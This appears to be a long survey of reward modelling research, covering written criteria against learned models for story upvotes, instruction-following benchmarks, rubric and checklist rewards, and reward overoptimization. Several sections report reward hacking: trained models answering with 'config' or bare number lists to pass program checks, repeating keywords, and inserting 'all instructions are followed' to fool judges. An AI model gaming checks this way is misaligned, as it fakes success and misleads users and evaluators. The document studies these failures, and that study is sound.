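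The comparison between the models uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen successful text a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The articulability gap is the full model's AUC minus the criteria model's.

This gap is meaningful only if the researchers found good criteria. They mainly did this by showing a language model some texts with their outcomes, asking it for criteria that would separate the texts by outcome, then showing it the texts that these criteria misclassified and asking for more. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. Then they revised the instructions for each criterion to make the judge's scores more consistent. The most useful criteria for predicting story upvotes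 included deliberate contrasts of image and tone, a rhythm that holds when read aloud, and small tensions that keep the reader reading.

### Estimating what the search missed

To estimate the value of criteria they had not found, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If most of the animals in the latest catch belong to species already recorded, few species probably remain. Here the catch is the latest round of proposed criteria. If that round raised the AUC by G, and a share μ of its proposals were new, the estimated value of everything still undiscovered is

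G × μ / (1 − μ)

This is the total that further rounds would add if each added μ times as much as the one before. For story upvotes, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, which gives about 0.009. The formula assumes that a search tends to find the most valuable criteria first. The researchers checked the formula by pretending to stop their searches early, and at all 30 stopping points the later gains stayed within the estimate.

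The formula failed a harder test that used criteria from other methods. The researchers ran three published discovery methods on the same 2,000 labelled texts per task and added the criteria these found to their own. For story upvotes, this raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.703, about four times the improvement the formula allowed for. The combined criteria beat the formula's estimate on ten of the 13 tasks that had one. The formula seems to predict what more of the same search would find, but not what a different search would. The researchers therefore used the combined criteria, plus the estimate, as their upper limit in this comparison.

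### A worked example: story upvotes

The story task uses r/WritingPrompts, the forum that supplied the votes for *LitBench*. Half of the task's 96,080 stories had a score of at least 10, and the researchers balanced the two halves for length. The criteria model had an AUC of 0.607 with eight criteria and 0.665 with 144, by which point it had almost stopped improving. The full model reached 0.792.

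Since guessing gives 0.5, the researchers measure each model's success from there. The share of the predictable preference that written criteria capture, which they call the articulated share, is

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 = 57%

The remaining 43% is the basis for the claim that much of readers' taste in stories is hard to put into words. But both numbers used to calculate it are open to revision.

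The full model may have learned from features that predict votes without making a story better. The researchers listed 70 such features for the story task and statistically removed their influence from the full model's scores, which lowered its AUC from 0.792 to 0.737. This raises the articulated share from 57% to 70% (0.165 / 0.237). The main text rounds the corrected AUC to 0.73, which would give 72%. The paper's discussion describes the full models as already corrected for these features, but the appendices show that the published 57% uses the uncorrected AUC.

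The table shows how much the answer depends on these choices.

| Criteria used | AUC with criteria | AUC of full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| The researchers' own | 0.665 | 0.737, corrected | 70% |
| Combined with other methods' | 0.703 | 0.792 | 70% |
| Combined, plus estimate for undiscovered criteria | 0.712 | 0.792 | 73% |
| Combined, plus estimate for undiscovered criteria | 0.712 | 0.737, corrected | 89% |

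The rows with the corrected AUC probably overstate what criteria can do, because they correct the full model but not the criteria model. The correction may also remove real quality. The 70 features include short, fragmented paragraphs and the amount of dialogue punctuation, which might be accidents of formatting or part of how a story controls its pace. The researchers used a language model to decide which features were irrelevant to quality, and acknowledge that no statistical test could settle the question.

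Even so, some gap remains in every row, and the researchers ruled out several simple explanations. Other ways of combining the criterion scores did not help. Fitting separate criteria models to different kinds of story left the gap almost unchanged (0.126 compared with 0.124), so it doesn't come from averaging over genres with opposite standards. When they added the part of the full model's score that the criteria could not reproduce to the criteria model, the AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.773, which shows that the full model had learned something about upvotes that the 144 criteria did not capture.

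The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Adding the other methods' criteria and the estimate for undiscovered ones cut the average unexplained share across 13 tasks from 38% to 21%. The researchers also corrected the full model for irrelevant features in 13 tasks, and it stayed ahead of the criteria model in only three: story upvotes, citations of academic papers, and one task about public comments on regulations, where the lead was tiny. They consider the other ten results uninformative because the correction is deliberately severe.

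### Editors, jokes and mathematics

Spangher and colleagues report no gap between the criteria model and the full model on the Wigleaf Top 50, an annual list of very short fiction chosen by a guest editor. The criteria model had an AUC of 0.605 and the full model 0.593. One would expect a large gap if literary taste were mostly impossible to put into words. But neither model predicted the editors' choices well, so the result doesn't show that an editor's taste is easy to write down. The rejected stories had all reached the same year's longlist, so the models had to make unusually fine distinctions, and the dataset contained only 404 winners.

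An early version of this task also shows how easily a full model can find a shortcut. The researchers had downloaded the winning stories from live websites and the others from an internet archive, and traces of the source predicted the winners with an AUC of 0.90. A simple word-frequency model scored 0.799 on this version, but only 0.541 once every story came from the archive.

Preferences between jokes were surprisingly easy to put into words. On Reddit's r/Jokes, the criteria model reached 0.721 and the full model 0.760, an articulated share of 85%. Useful criteria included how shareable a joke was and whether it misled the reader before a reveal. Programs did much worse, capturing 30% of the predictable preference in the median humour task, while programs and written criteria together captured 85%. This roughly fits Sibley's argument, since a criterion such as "misdirection" still needs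 a judge who can recognise it.

The researchers also found gaps of 8–26% in mathematics and 8–28% in coding, where developers often rely on automatic checks. The tasks were to predict which answer a user accepted or voted for, or whether a project's maintainers merged a proposed change, rather than whether the work was correct. Checks of correctness barely predicted which mathematical answers users accepted, with AUCs of at most 0.55, while written criteria such as a brief, clear argument reached about 0.65. The 28% in coding comes from a full model that the researchers call provisional because they trained it differently from the others.

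Across the 28 tasks, the unexplained share was smallest for experts' selections and largest for community votes. It tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Spangher and colleagues consider this consistent with Collins's account of knowledge held by a group, but they concede in an appendix that the number of people largely restates the type of decision. One person accepts an answer, a few reviewers assess a paper and a crowd votes on a story. These decisions differ in many other ways, so the tasks can't show that group size causes the difference in the unexplained share.

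### Choosing a text by each model

A difference in AUC matters to developers only if it changes which text a model picks. The researchers tested this on groups of human-written texts that answered the same question or prompt, where people had favoured some texts over others. Each model picked the text it scored highest in each group, and the researchers counted how often people had favoured that text. The full model did better than the criteria model in 13 of 16 tasks. For stories, it picked a successful text 6.1 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 10.7). When only one of the two models picked a successful story, it was the full model about 60% of the time. For citations of academic papers, the full model's lead was 17.1 points.

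This supports using the full model to select human writing, at least when its training data comes from the same readers. It also shows that a small gap isn't always harmless. Accepted mathematical answers had a smaller gap than highly voted ones, but using criteria caused a larger loss for them because the competing answers had closer scores.

The researchers then applied both models to texts written by language models. For each prompt, they generated 18 responses using three language models and six sets of instructions, and added the human-written responses. The full model's top-scoring response ranked on average at about the 70th percentile under the criteria model, while the criteria model's top-scoring response ranked at about the 60th percentile under the full model. From this they argue that selecting by written criteria loses unwritten preference, while selecting by the full model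 loses less of what the criteria measure.

No people judged these generated texts, so the experiment shows only how the two models' scores differ. The asymmetry may also follow from the models' design. The full model can learn whatever the criteria measure, from the text or from the criterion scores, so the texts it scores highest should do fairly well on the criteria. The criteria model has no access to the rest of what the full model learned. The researchers also did not train a policy on either model, and such training would optimise the scores much more strongly than choosing from about 20 texts.

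Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria model generally favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, and the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For a prompt about a necromancer, for example, the criteria model chose a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with top marks for escalation and payoff but none for voice. The full model chose a first-person account without dialogue, with the opposite scores.

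### What may lie in the gap

Rhythm, subtext and voice all have names, which suggests that naming a quality is not the main difficulty. The researchers asked two people to look at 50 texts with large gaps for each task and describe what the texts had in common. The pair often mentioned clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could identify these qualities but struggled to explain them further, much as Sibley would expect of taste words.

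Novelty may also cause a gap between the two models. The full model learns from tens of thousands of texts from the same community, so it can detect which ideas have become common there. The judge in the criteria model reads one text at a time, so it may lack the information to apply a criterion such as "avoids ideas that this forum has seen too often", even when the criterion is clear. Spangher and colleagues count familiarity with what a community has seen as part of learning its taste. A developer might be able to supply some of that familiarity by giving the judge earlier texts for comparison.

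The size of the gap also depends on which model applies the criteria. Replacing the judge changed the criteria model's AUC by up to 0.031, and tailoring the instructions to each judge raised it by as much as 0.05 in peer review. The gap for stories is larger than either figure, but many of the other gaps are not. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, so an experienced editor's criteria might do better than those the automated search found.

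Upvotes also record taste imperfectly. Readers see some stories earlier or more often than others, and the researchers list the time of posting as a weakness of these labels. *LitBench* reduced this problem by controlling for timing. A model that reads only the text cannot predict votes that depend purely on luck in who sees a story. But a fashionable subject or an eye-catching opening might attract votes from people who would not call the story good, and the full model would learn to reward those features. More training data could make this model more accurate and widen the gap without showing whether the model had become better at predicting taste or popularity.

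For these reasons, Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. They define the gap by what the criteria model fails to predict and argue for a tacit component by excluding other explanations. The gap also does not show that reward models need pairwise labels. The full model captured preferences that the written criteria missed, yet it learned from texts marked as successful or unsuccessful, without preference pairs, and gives each text a single score. The researchers recommend learning from people's everyday choices over asking annotators to compare pairs, partly because they expect people under observation to fall back on preferences they can explain. They did not test this by training a model on each kind of data.

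## Instruction following: what can be checked and what must be judged

Instruction following should be easier to grade than fiction, because a user who gives an instruction states at least some criteria, while people who vote for a story on Reddit don't say beforehand what they want from it. But one sentence can combine demands that a program can check with demands that need a judge, and the user may leave other wishes unsaid.

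### Sorting one request

Suppose a user asks for "a warm apology to a client, under 120 words, without admitting fault".

| Demand | What can settle it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Under 120 words | A program | Whether the greeting and signature count |
| Without admitting fault | A careful judge | Whether "we should have called you sooner" admits fault |
| Warm | A judge, though readers will differ | How much warmth suits this client |
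| Unstated wishes | Only the user | What went wrong, whether to offer a refund, which demand matters most |

A program could search the draft for phrases such as "our fault", but it would miss "we should have called you sooner", which a careful reader would notice. Warmth is harder to judge because it is partly a matter of taste.

The demands also conflict, since the warmest apologies accept responsibility, and the user hasn't said which demand matters more. Zhang and colleagues found that underspecified requests like this one were among the causes of disagreement in preference data.

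A program can check some instructions only in part. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to bold all adjectives that express feelings. A program can find the bold words but can't reliably identify which adjectives express feelings. If a user wants ten titles of no more than eight words each, a program can count the words, but only after identifying which parts of the response are titles.

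### Tests that a program can mark

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark limited to instructions that a program can check. They left out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because they considered the standard for meeting them too unclear to test. IFEval has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction, such as using no commas, writing at least a given number of words or mentioning a keyword three times.

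Even these instructions have borderline cases. If a user wants an email to end with a particular postscript and the model puts it in bold, the formatting marks make a simple text match fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore report both a strict and a loose score. The loose check tries eight versions of the response, with the formatting marks, the first line or the last line removed in various combinations, and passes the response if any version complies. This allows harmless additions such as "Sure, here it is", but it can also pass a response whose first line puts it over a word limit.

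In 2023, GPT-4 met every instruction in 76.9% of IFEval's prompts under strict scoring. By 2025, many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models too narrowly on IFEval's 25 types of instruction. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong models at the time, scored below 50% on it.

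### Training on the checks

A program that grades a test can also supply the reward in training. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 further constraints for training and added them, along with IFEval's, to ordinary requests. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on which constraints a response met.

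The table shows results for Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained with DPO on preference pairs. AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness by having a language model compare the tested model's responses with those of a reference model.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on checks | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Program checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
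| Program checks and a preference reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on the checks generalised to constraints the model had not seen, but it made the model less helpful. In one example, a user posed a problem about discounting potted flowers and asked for an answer of at least 972 words that included certain keywords. The model ignored the problem and repeated the keywords over and over.

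To counter this, the researchers added a reward model trained on preferences. A response that met at least one constraint gained a point if this model scored it above 7, roughly the model's average score, and lost half a point otherwise. This recovered most of the lost helpfulness but lost most of the gain on IFBench. The run lasted 1,100 steps, compared with about 2,000 for a typical run, so longer training might have preserved more of the gain.

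The researchers also tested whether preference pairs could teach the same constraints. They paired responses that met every constraint with responses to the same prompt that missed at least one, then trained on these pairs with DPO. Starting from the same preference-trained model, DPO reached 79.7% on IFEval and GRPO 89.7%. On IFBench the scores were much closer, at 29.3% and 30.6%. Noisy labels can't explain the gap, because a program had checked every pair. But the pairs came from five other models, while GRPO learned from the policy's own responses, so the experiment doesn't show that the pairwise format caused the difference.

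### Full marks for empty answers

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem in much stronger models. They gave IFBench prompts to leading models and had three language models rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the underlying request. Models that met more constraints tended to get lower ratings. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full credit from the program. The judges rated this answer 2.00, but they rated the model's answer to the same request without the constraint 9.33. The constraint doesn't excuse the poor answer, because a full explanation can include exactly five numbers.

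The researchers then trained five configurations of small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using only the program checks. After training, the models met the constraints on 44.9% of IFBench prompts, up from 27.0%, but the average quality of their answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96. One model, asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, passed the check by answering "config".

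Their remedy, CALIF, uses the starting model to estimate what a normal answer looks like. Before training, this model writes one response to the full prompt and one to the request without its constraints, which for the apology might be "write an apology to a client". The method then calculates the probability the starting model assigns to each response given only the unconstrained request, averaged over the tokens. These two averages set the lower and upper limits of a range.

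During training, a response that meets at least one constraint earns a small bonus if its average probability is within the range. A response below the range keeps its reward for meeting constraints but gets no bonus. A response above the range gets no reward at all, because repetitive text can be extremely predictable. When the researchers removed both limits and rewarded higher probability, one model's responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average and filled with repetition.

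CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.6%, a gain less than half as large as that from training on the checks alone, but it kept average quality at 4.59. On three other benchmarks, which use written criteria, it improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for training on the checks alone. A stronger KL penalty did not achieve the same result, because constraint satisfaction improved by less than a point when the penalty was high enough to restore one model's original quality.

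Language models supplied all these quality ratings, so it's unclear how far human readers would agree. Yoon and colleagues also tried basing the bonus on a language model's quality ratings. This gave higher quality than CALIF in three of four tests, but lower constraint satisfaction in all four.

### How well judges apply the criteria

Constraints such as "warm" and "without admitting fault" need a judge, and Wen and colleagues measured how reliable judges are. Their benchmark contains 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 language models. Each instruction has about five constraints and about seven responses. All the responses to a given instruction come from the same model, so that differences in general writing style matter less. One response ranks above another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. With this rule, nobody has to decide whether,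 for example, warmth matters more than length.

Programs checked the constraints that came with a script, and pairs of annotators judged the rest. The annotators initially agreed on 92% of judgements, with a kappa of 0.67. Kappa reached 0.87 in a later round of cross-checking, but that figure measures agreement with the final labels, not agreement between independent annotators. Even 0.67 is far above the weighted kappas that Zhang and colleagues found for overall preferences, which were all below 0.4. However, the comparison overstates how much more annotators agree on individual constraints than on overall preferences, because Wen and colleagues had first removed ambiguous instructions. They also discarded 28.8% of the ranked pairs after further review, including pairs in which the lower-ranked response was better written.

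The researchers scored judges by Kendall correlation, which is 1 when a judge's ranking matches the reference, 0 when the two are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. A separate group of people provided the human score.

| Judge | With a list of constraints | Without a list |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
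| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Best dedicated reward model | not tested | 0.133 |

Judges came closer to matching people at confirming that a response met a constraint than at spotting violations. They did best on numerical and format constraints, such as a fixed number of lines or a JSON layout. They were furthest behind people on style, such as tone or literary genre, and on situation, such as writing in the role of Churchill near the end of the Second World War. The strongest judges tested date from around the end of 2025, so newer models may have narrowed these gaps.

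Dedicated reward models scored low partly because they lacked the list, since general models also did worse without one. But the strongest general models still did much better than the reward models under the same conditions. The difference can be smaller in practice than it is in the correlations. When each judge picked the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions, Gemini 3 Flash's choices met 85.4% of the constraints, and those of Skywork-Reward-V2, the best dedicated reward model, met 81.7%.

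Checkable constraints can also conflict. A program can check whether a response meets each one, but deciding which takes priority requires judgement. In some of the benchmark's prompts, a developer's standing instructions require one sentence in double quotation marks, while the user asks for at least two sentences in single ones. The benchmark gives priority to the developer. On instructions from the source that supplied most of these conflicts, most judges ranked responses worse than chance because they sided with the user.

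### Turning a request into a checklist

A developer can make judging easier by breaking a request into yes-or-no questions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), by Viswanathan and colleagues, tested two ways to write these questions automatically. The direct method asks a language model to extract them from the instruction. The other method first generates responses of varying quality, then asks the model to list the ways they could fail and weight each item from 0 to 100. This can bring out expectations the user did not state.

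Viswanathan and colleagues used the second method to write checklists for 130,000 real user requests. A language model with 72 billion parameters then scored each response 25 times on each item, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged these scores to reduce noise. Where a program could check an item exactly, the program's result, either 0 or 100, counted for half the item's score. The researchers then took a weighted average of the item scores to get one score per response.

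The researchers sampled two responses to each request from the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them with DPO. The method therefore still uses preference pairs and a single score for each response, and changes only the source of the judgement.

For comparison, they used two public scalar reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to label pairs in much the same way. They also had the 72-billion-parameter judge give overall scores without a checklist.

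| Benchmark | Before | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge without checklist | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict, all constraints met | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench, share of requirements met | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
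| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The first three benchmarks test stated constraints, and checklists did best on all of them, though the gain on IFEval was negligible under strict scoring and 2.3 points under loose scoring. Skywork did better than checklists on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which test general helpfulness. The paper's title therefore holds for stated constraints but not for general helpfulness. Its claim also concerns off-the-shelf reward models, which had not been trained on comparable judgements of these requests.

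The comparison with the same judge is fairer because only the checklist and the program checks differ. Adding them gives a clear benefit on every benchmark. Without a checklist, the judge often missed serious faults. For example, when a user asked for a Spanish translation, it gave 100 points both to a perfect answer and to a garbled one that mixed several languages.

On FollowBench, checklists raised the score on content constraints, which limit what an answer may cover, from 60.0 to 66.4, while Skywork lowered it to 52.8. The style score started at 87.3 and rose to 90.7 with checklists and 89.3 with ArmoRM, so training on the reward model's pairs worked almost as well for style. These style scores depend on automatic judges, which are less reliable on style than on format.

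On the harder chat questions in RewardBench, the Skywork reward model picked the preferred response 89.9% of the time and the checklist method 80.7%, but Skywork was not better for training models to follow constraints. Many of those comparisons presumably depend on qualities other than whether a response follows each part of an instruction.

### Rubrics written by experts

Automatically written checklists may misread what a user wants. *AdvancedIF*, a benchmark from Meta (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), instead uses rubrics written by human experts. It has 1,645 prompts, each with a rubric of up to 20 criteria. Each expert wrote the rubrics for their own prompts, which reduces the risk that a prompt and its rubric express different intentions. The experts avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions and kept only those on which a model had failed. A response passes only if it meets every criterion.

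To train a policy at scale, He and colleagues taught one model to write rubrics and another to apply them. The second learned from experts' yes-or-no verdicts on individual criteria. Its agreement with people, measured by F1 (where 1 is perfect), rose from 0.515 to 0.728. Training Llama 4 Maverick with these models increased its AdvancedIF score from 51.4% to 58.1%. Its score on MultiChallenge, another benchmark with human-written rubrics, rose from 37.4% to 40.3%, while its IFEval score hardly changed (89.9% to 90.0%).

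The gain on AdvancedIF depends on the grader, o3-mini, whose agreement with people was 0.723. He et al. also did not train a policy with a preference reward model for comparison, so their experiment shows that rubrics work but not that they work better than preferences.

In early experiments, the policy learned to add sentences such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving high marks. The researchers largely stopped this by adding two criteria, one against such self-evaluation and one against responses that end mid-sentence. Viswanathan and colleagues had run into a similar problem when their policy wrote summaries of a response instead of the response itself. To every checklist, they added a requirement that the response address the request directly and suit its context.

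*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, October 2026) reports the same trick in a later comparison of policies trained with several rubric-based reward models. The most accurate pairwise model produced a policy whose responses claimed to follow the instructions, but which scored below the starting policy on IFEval. The paper's own reward model scores one response at a time and can run Python code to check constraints such as word counts. With 4 billion parameters, it gave better overall results than pairwise rubric models twice its size, most clearly on instruction following.

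Liu and Wang write criteria from the instruction alone, because criteria drawn from sample responses can miss a requirement that all the samples meet or all violate. In the checklist experiments, however, training with checklists based on sample responses produced a policy that scored better on IFEval and FollowBench than training with checklists extracted directly from the instruction. The methods differ in too many other ways for these results to show which source of criteria is better.

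### Weighing one demand against another

Even perfect verdicts on each criterion don't determine which response is best. Suppose a judge scores two drafts of the apology, neither of which admits fault. The first gets 95 out of 100 for warmth but runs to 125 words. The second has only 110 words but gets 20 for warmth.

Under a checklist with equal weights, a program gives the warm draft 0 for length. If the language model fails to detect that the draft is too long and gives it 80, the item's score is their average, 40. The warm draft then averages (40 + 95 + 100) / 3 = 78, and the cold one (100 + 20 + 100) / 3 = 73, so the warm draft wins.

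Liu and Wang instead separate hard rules from graded principles and calculate

score = hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

The second part is always below 1, so warmth can't make up for breaking a hard rule. If length and fault are hard rules, the cold draft now wins, with a score of 2 + 20/101 = 2.20 against the warm draft's 1 + 95/101 = 1.94.

He et al. reward a response only if it meets every criterion. The warm draft fails the length criterion and the cold one fails the warmth criterion, so both get zero. In their experiments, a model trained with this rule scored 58.1% on AdvancedIF, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met. Part of that advantage arises because the benchmark also requires responses to meet every criterion.

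Each formula imposes a choice that the user did not make. Some users would accept five extra words for a warmer letter, but others have a form that cuts off text at 120 words. Criteria and preferences can also disagree. For their training data, Liu and Wang had a strong language model write a rubric for each of 41,388 requests and score the two responses separately. In about a fifth of cases, the response that people or an AI judge had rejected got the higher score. Some of those preference labels may be wrong, but others may reflect qualities or priorities that the rubric missed.

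### Where preference labels are still needed

Checking a word limit requires no preference labels, and training on such labels can make a model worse at obeying the limit. Stated criteria that require judgement do need human labels, at least to train or test the judge, but the labels can be yes-or-no verdicts on individual criteria. Annotators give these verdicts fairly consistently when the request is clear. Automatic judges lag furthest behind people on criteria about style and situation.

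Preference labels are most useful for what the user left unsaid, including how to balance competing demands and whether the answer is good beyond meeting its constraints. The preference reward model that restored Tülu's helpfulness supplied this kind of information, as did Skywork on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. But language models judge both of those benchmarks, and they may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward models. Constraint tests provide little evidence about how models handle what the user left unsaid, because by design they exclude ambiguous requests or direct conflicts between a task and its constraints.

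CALIF preserved answer quality without new preference labels, so a developer may not need such labels at every stage of training. But it relies on a starting model that already answers well, and the Tülu model in those experiments had learned to do so partly from preference pairs.

This suggests collecting preferences only between responses that already meet the stated demands. For the apology, a developer would show the user two drafts, both under 120 words and neither admitting fault, and ask which one they would send.

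## What happens when a model is trained against preference scores

A reward model learns from a fixed set of texts, and developers measure its held-out accuracy on more texts of the same kind. As the policy trains, it writes new texts and moves towards whatever scores well, which may include kinds of writing that were rare or absent in the preference data. Held-out accuracy gives little information about how the reward model will score such writing.

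Suppose a reward model ranks stories correctly, except that it always scores a story that opens with a storm above one that doesn't. If exactly one story opens with a storm in 4% of the test pairs, and it is the worse story in half of those, the reward model is 98% accurate. But if a policy trained against this reward model occasionally opens with a storm, those stories will outscore all the others, and training will make storms more common until nearly every story has one. A second reward model that makes random errors on 10% of pairs is less accurate, but its errors slow training without favouring any particular kind of story.

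### Rising scores and falling quality

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking quality through whole training runs would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" evaluator in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each as preferred, and used 90% of the pairs to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold evaluator.

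They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy's favourite is kept. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed these curves:

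best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much quality the policy gains at first, and β how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. (This β is not the strength of the KL penalty.) If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to its starting value when d is 5. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted their later results for up to 60,000.

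Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their scores stayed reliable for longer. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

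For the gold score to fall, its relationship to the proxy score has to change. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall, because if half the variation in proxy scores is noise, about half of any increase is still real and the gold score still goes up. Gao and colleagues describe a dataset in which longer answers are always better. A proxy trained on it learns to reward length, and keeps rewarding it after extra length has stopped helping. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

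This experiment helps separate the possible causes of failure. The labels contained no disagreement or carelessness, and a single score could represent true quality perfectly because the gold evaluator was itself a scalar reward model. The proxies still failed, because they had too little data or capacity to match the gold evaluator on everything the policy came to write. In practice, labels may also not reflect what people want, a problem the experiment leaves out.

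Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, in DPO and related methods. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Developers can instead collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each round, would add βd log k to the final gold score. They assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round, but did not test this.

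### Accurate judges and useful judges

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar experiment on stories. The gold evaluator was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories from *LitBench*. On held-out pairs, it picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. The researchers used it to relabel about 21,800 pairs, then trained smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the new labels. Some judges only answered "A" or "B", while others wrote out their reasoning first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often on fixed pairs of human stories.

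The researchers then used the judges to train policies with online DPO, which builds preference pairs from the current policy's outputs. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the judge compared them in both orders. The researchers dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the gold evaluator compared the policies' stories, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings.

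The answer-only judges produced policies with higher peak ratings than the reasoning judges did in seven of eight matched settings. The table shows the answer-only judges' lead, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 |
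| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only policy leads by 126 points on average, so the gold evaluator would choose its story about 67% of the time. The intervals reflect only uncertainty from the recorded comparisons. The researchers trained each policy once, so a second run might give a different gap.

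In one case, a reasoning judge and the policy trained against it each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings are on different scales, so their values can't be compared directly.

Even among versions of the same judge, the more accurate one did not always train the better policy. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% during training, but the version saved at 79.2% trained a better policy than the final one. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust to optimization, but their reward models all had the same design and differed only in size and data.

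Large differences in judge accuracy still matter. Training the 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge, instead of using it off the shelf, raised the policy's peak gold rating from 476 to 961. Larger judges also generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. Not every run had moved too far from its starting point. Loosening the DPO setting that holds a policy close to that point, from 0.1 to 0.002, raised the peak gold rating from about 380 to about 1,120.

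Raychev and colleagues suggest two reasons why a judge's accuracy and its usefulness can differ. A wrong label changes the policy more on some pairs than on others, so two judges with the same error rate can change it in different ways. The judges also determine which pairs are dropped, and therefore which ones the policy learns from. The researchers' records were not detailed enough to test either explanation.

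The results also don't show that reasoning makes a judge less useful, because the two kinds of judge were trained differently. The answer-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning. A bigger problem is that the gold evaluator is an answer-only Qwen3 model, like the judges that did better, and they may share its biases. Its verdicts agreed with Reddit votes on human stories, but nobody checked whether they agreed with people's judgments of the stories the policies generated.

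In the setting where judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories opened with the same line when its gold rating was highest. A reader of one story might not mind, but it is hard to accept a set of such stories as the best the policy could do.

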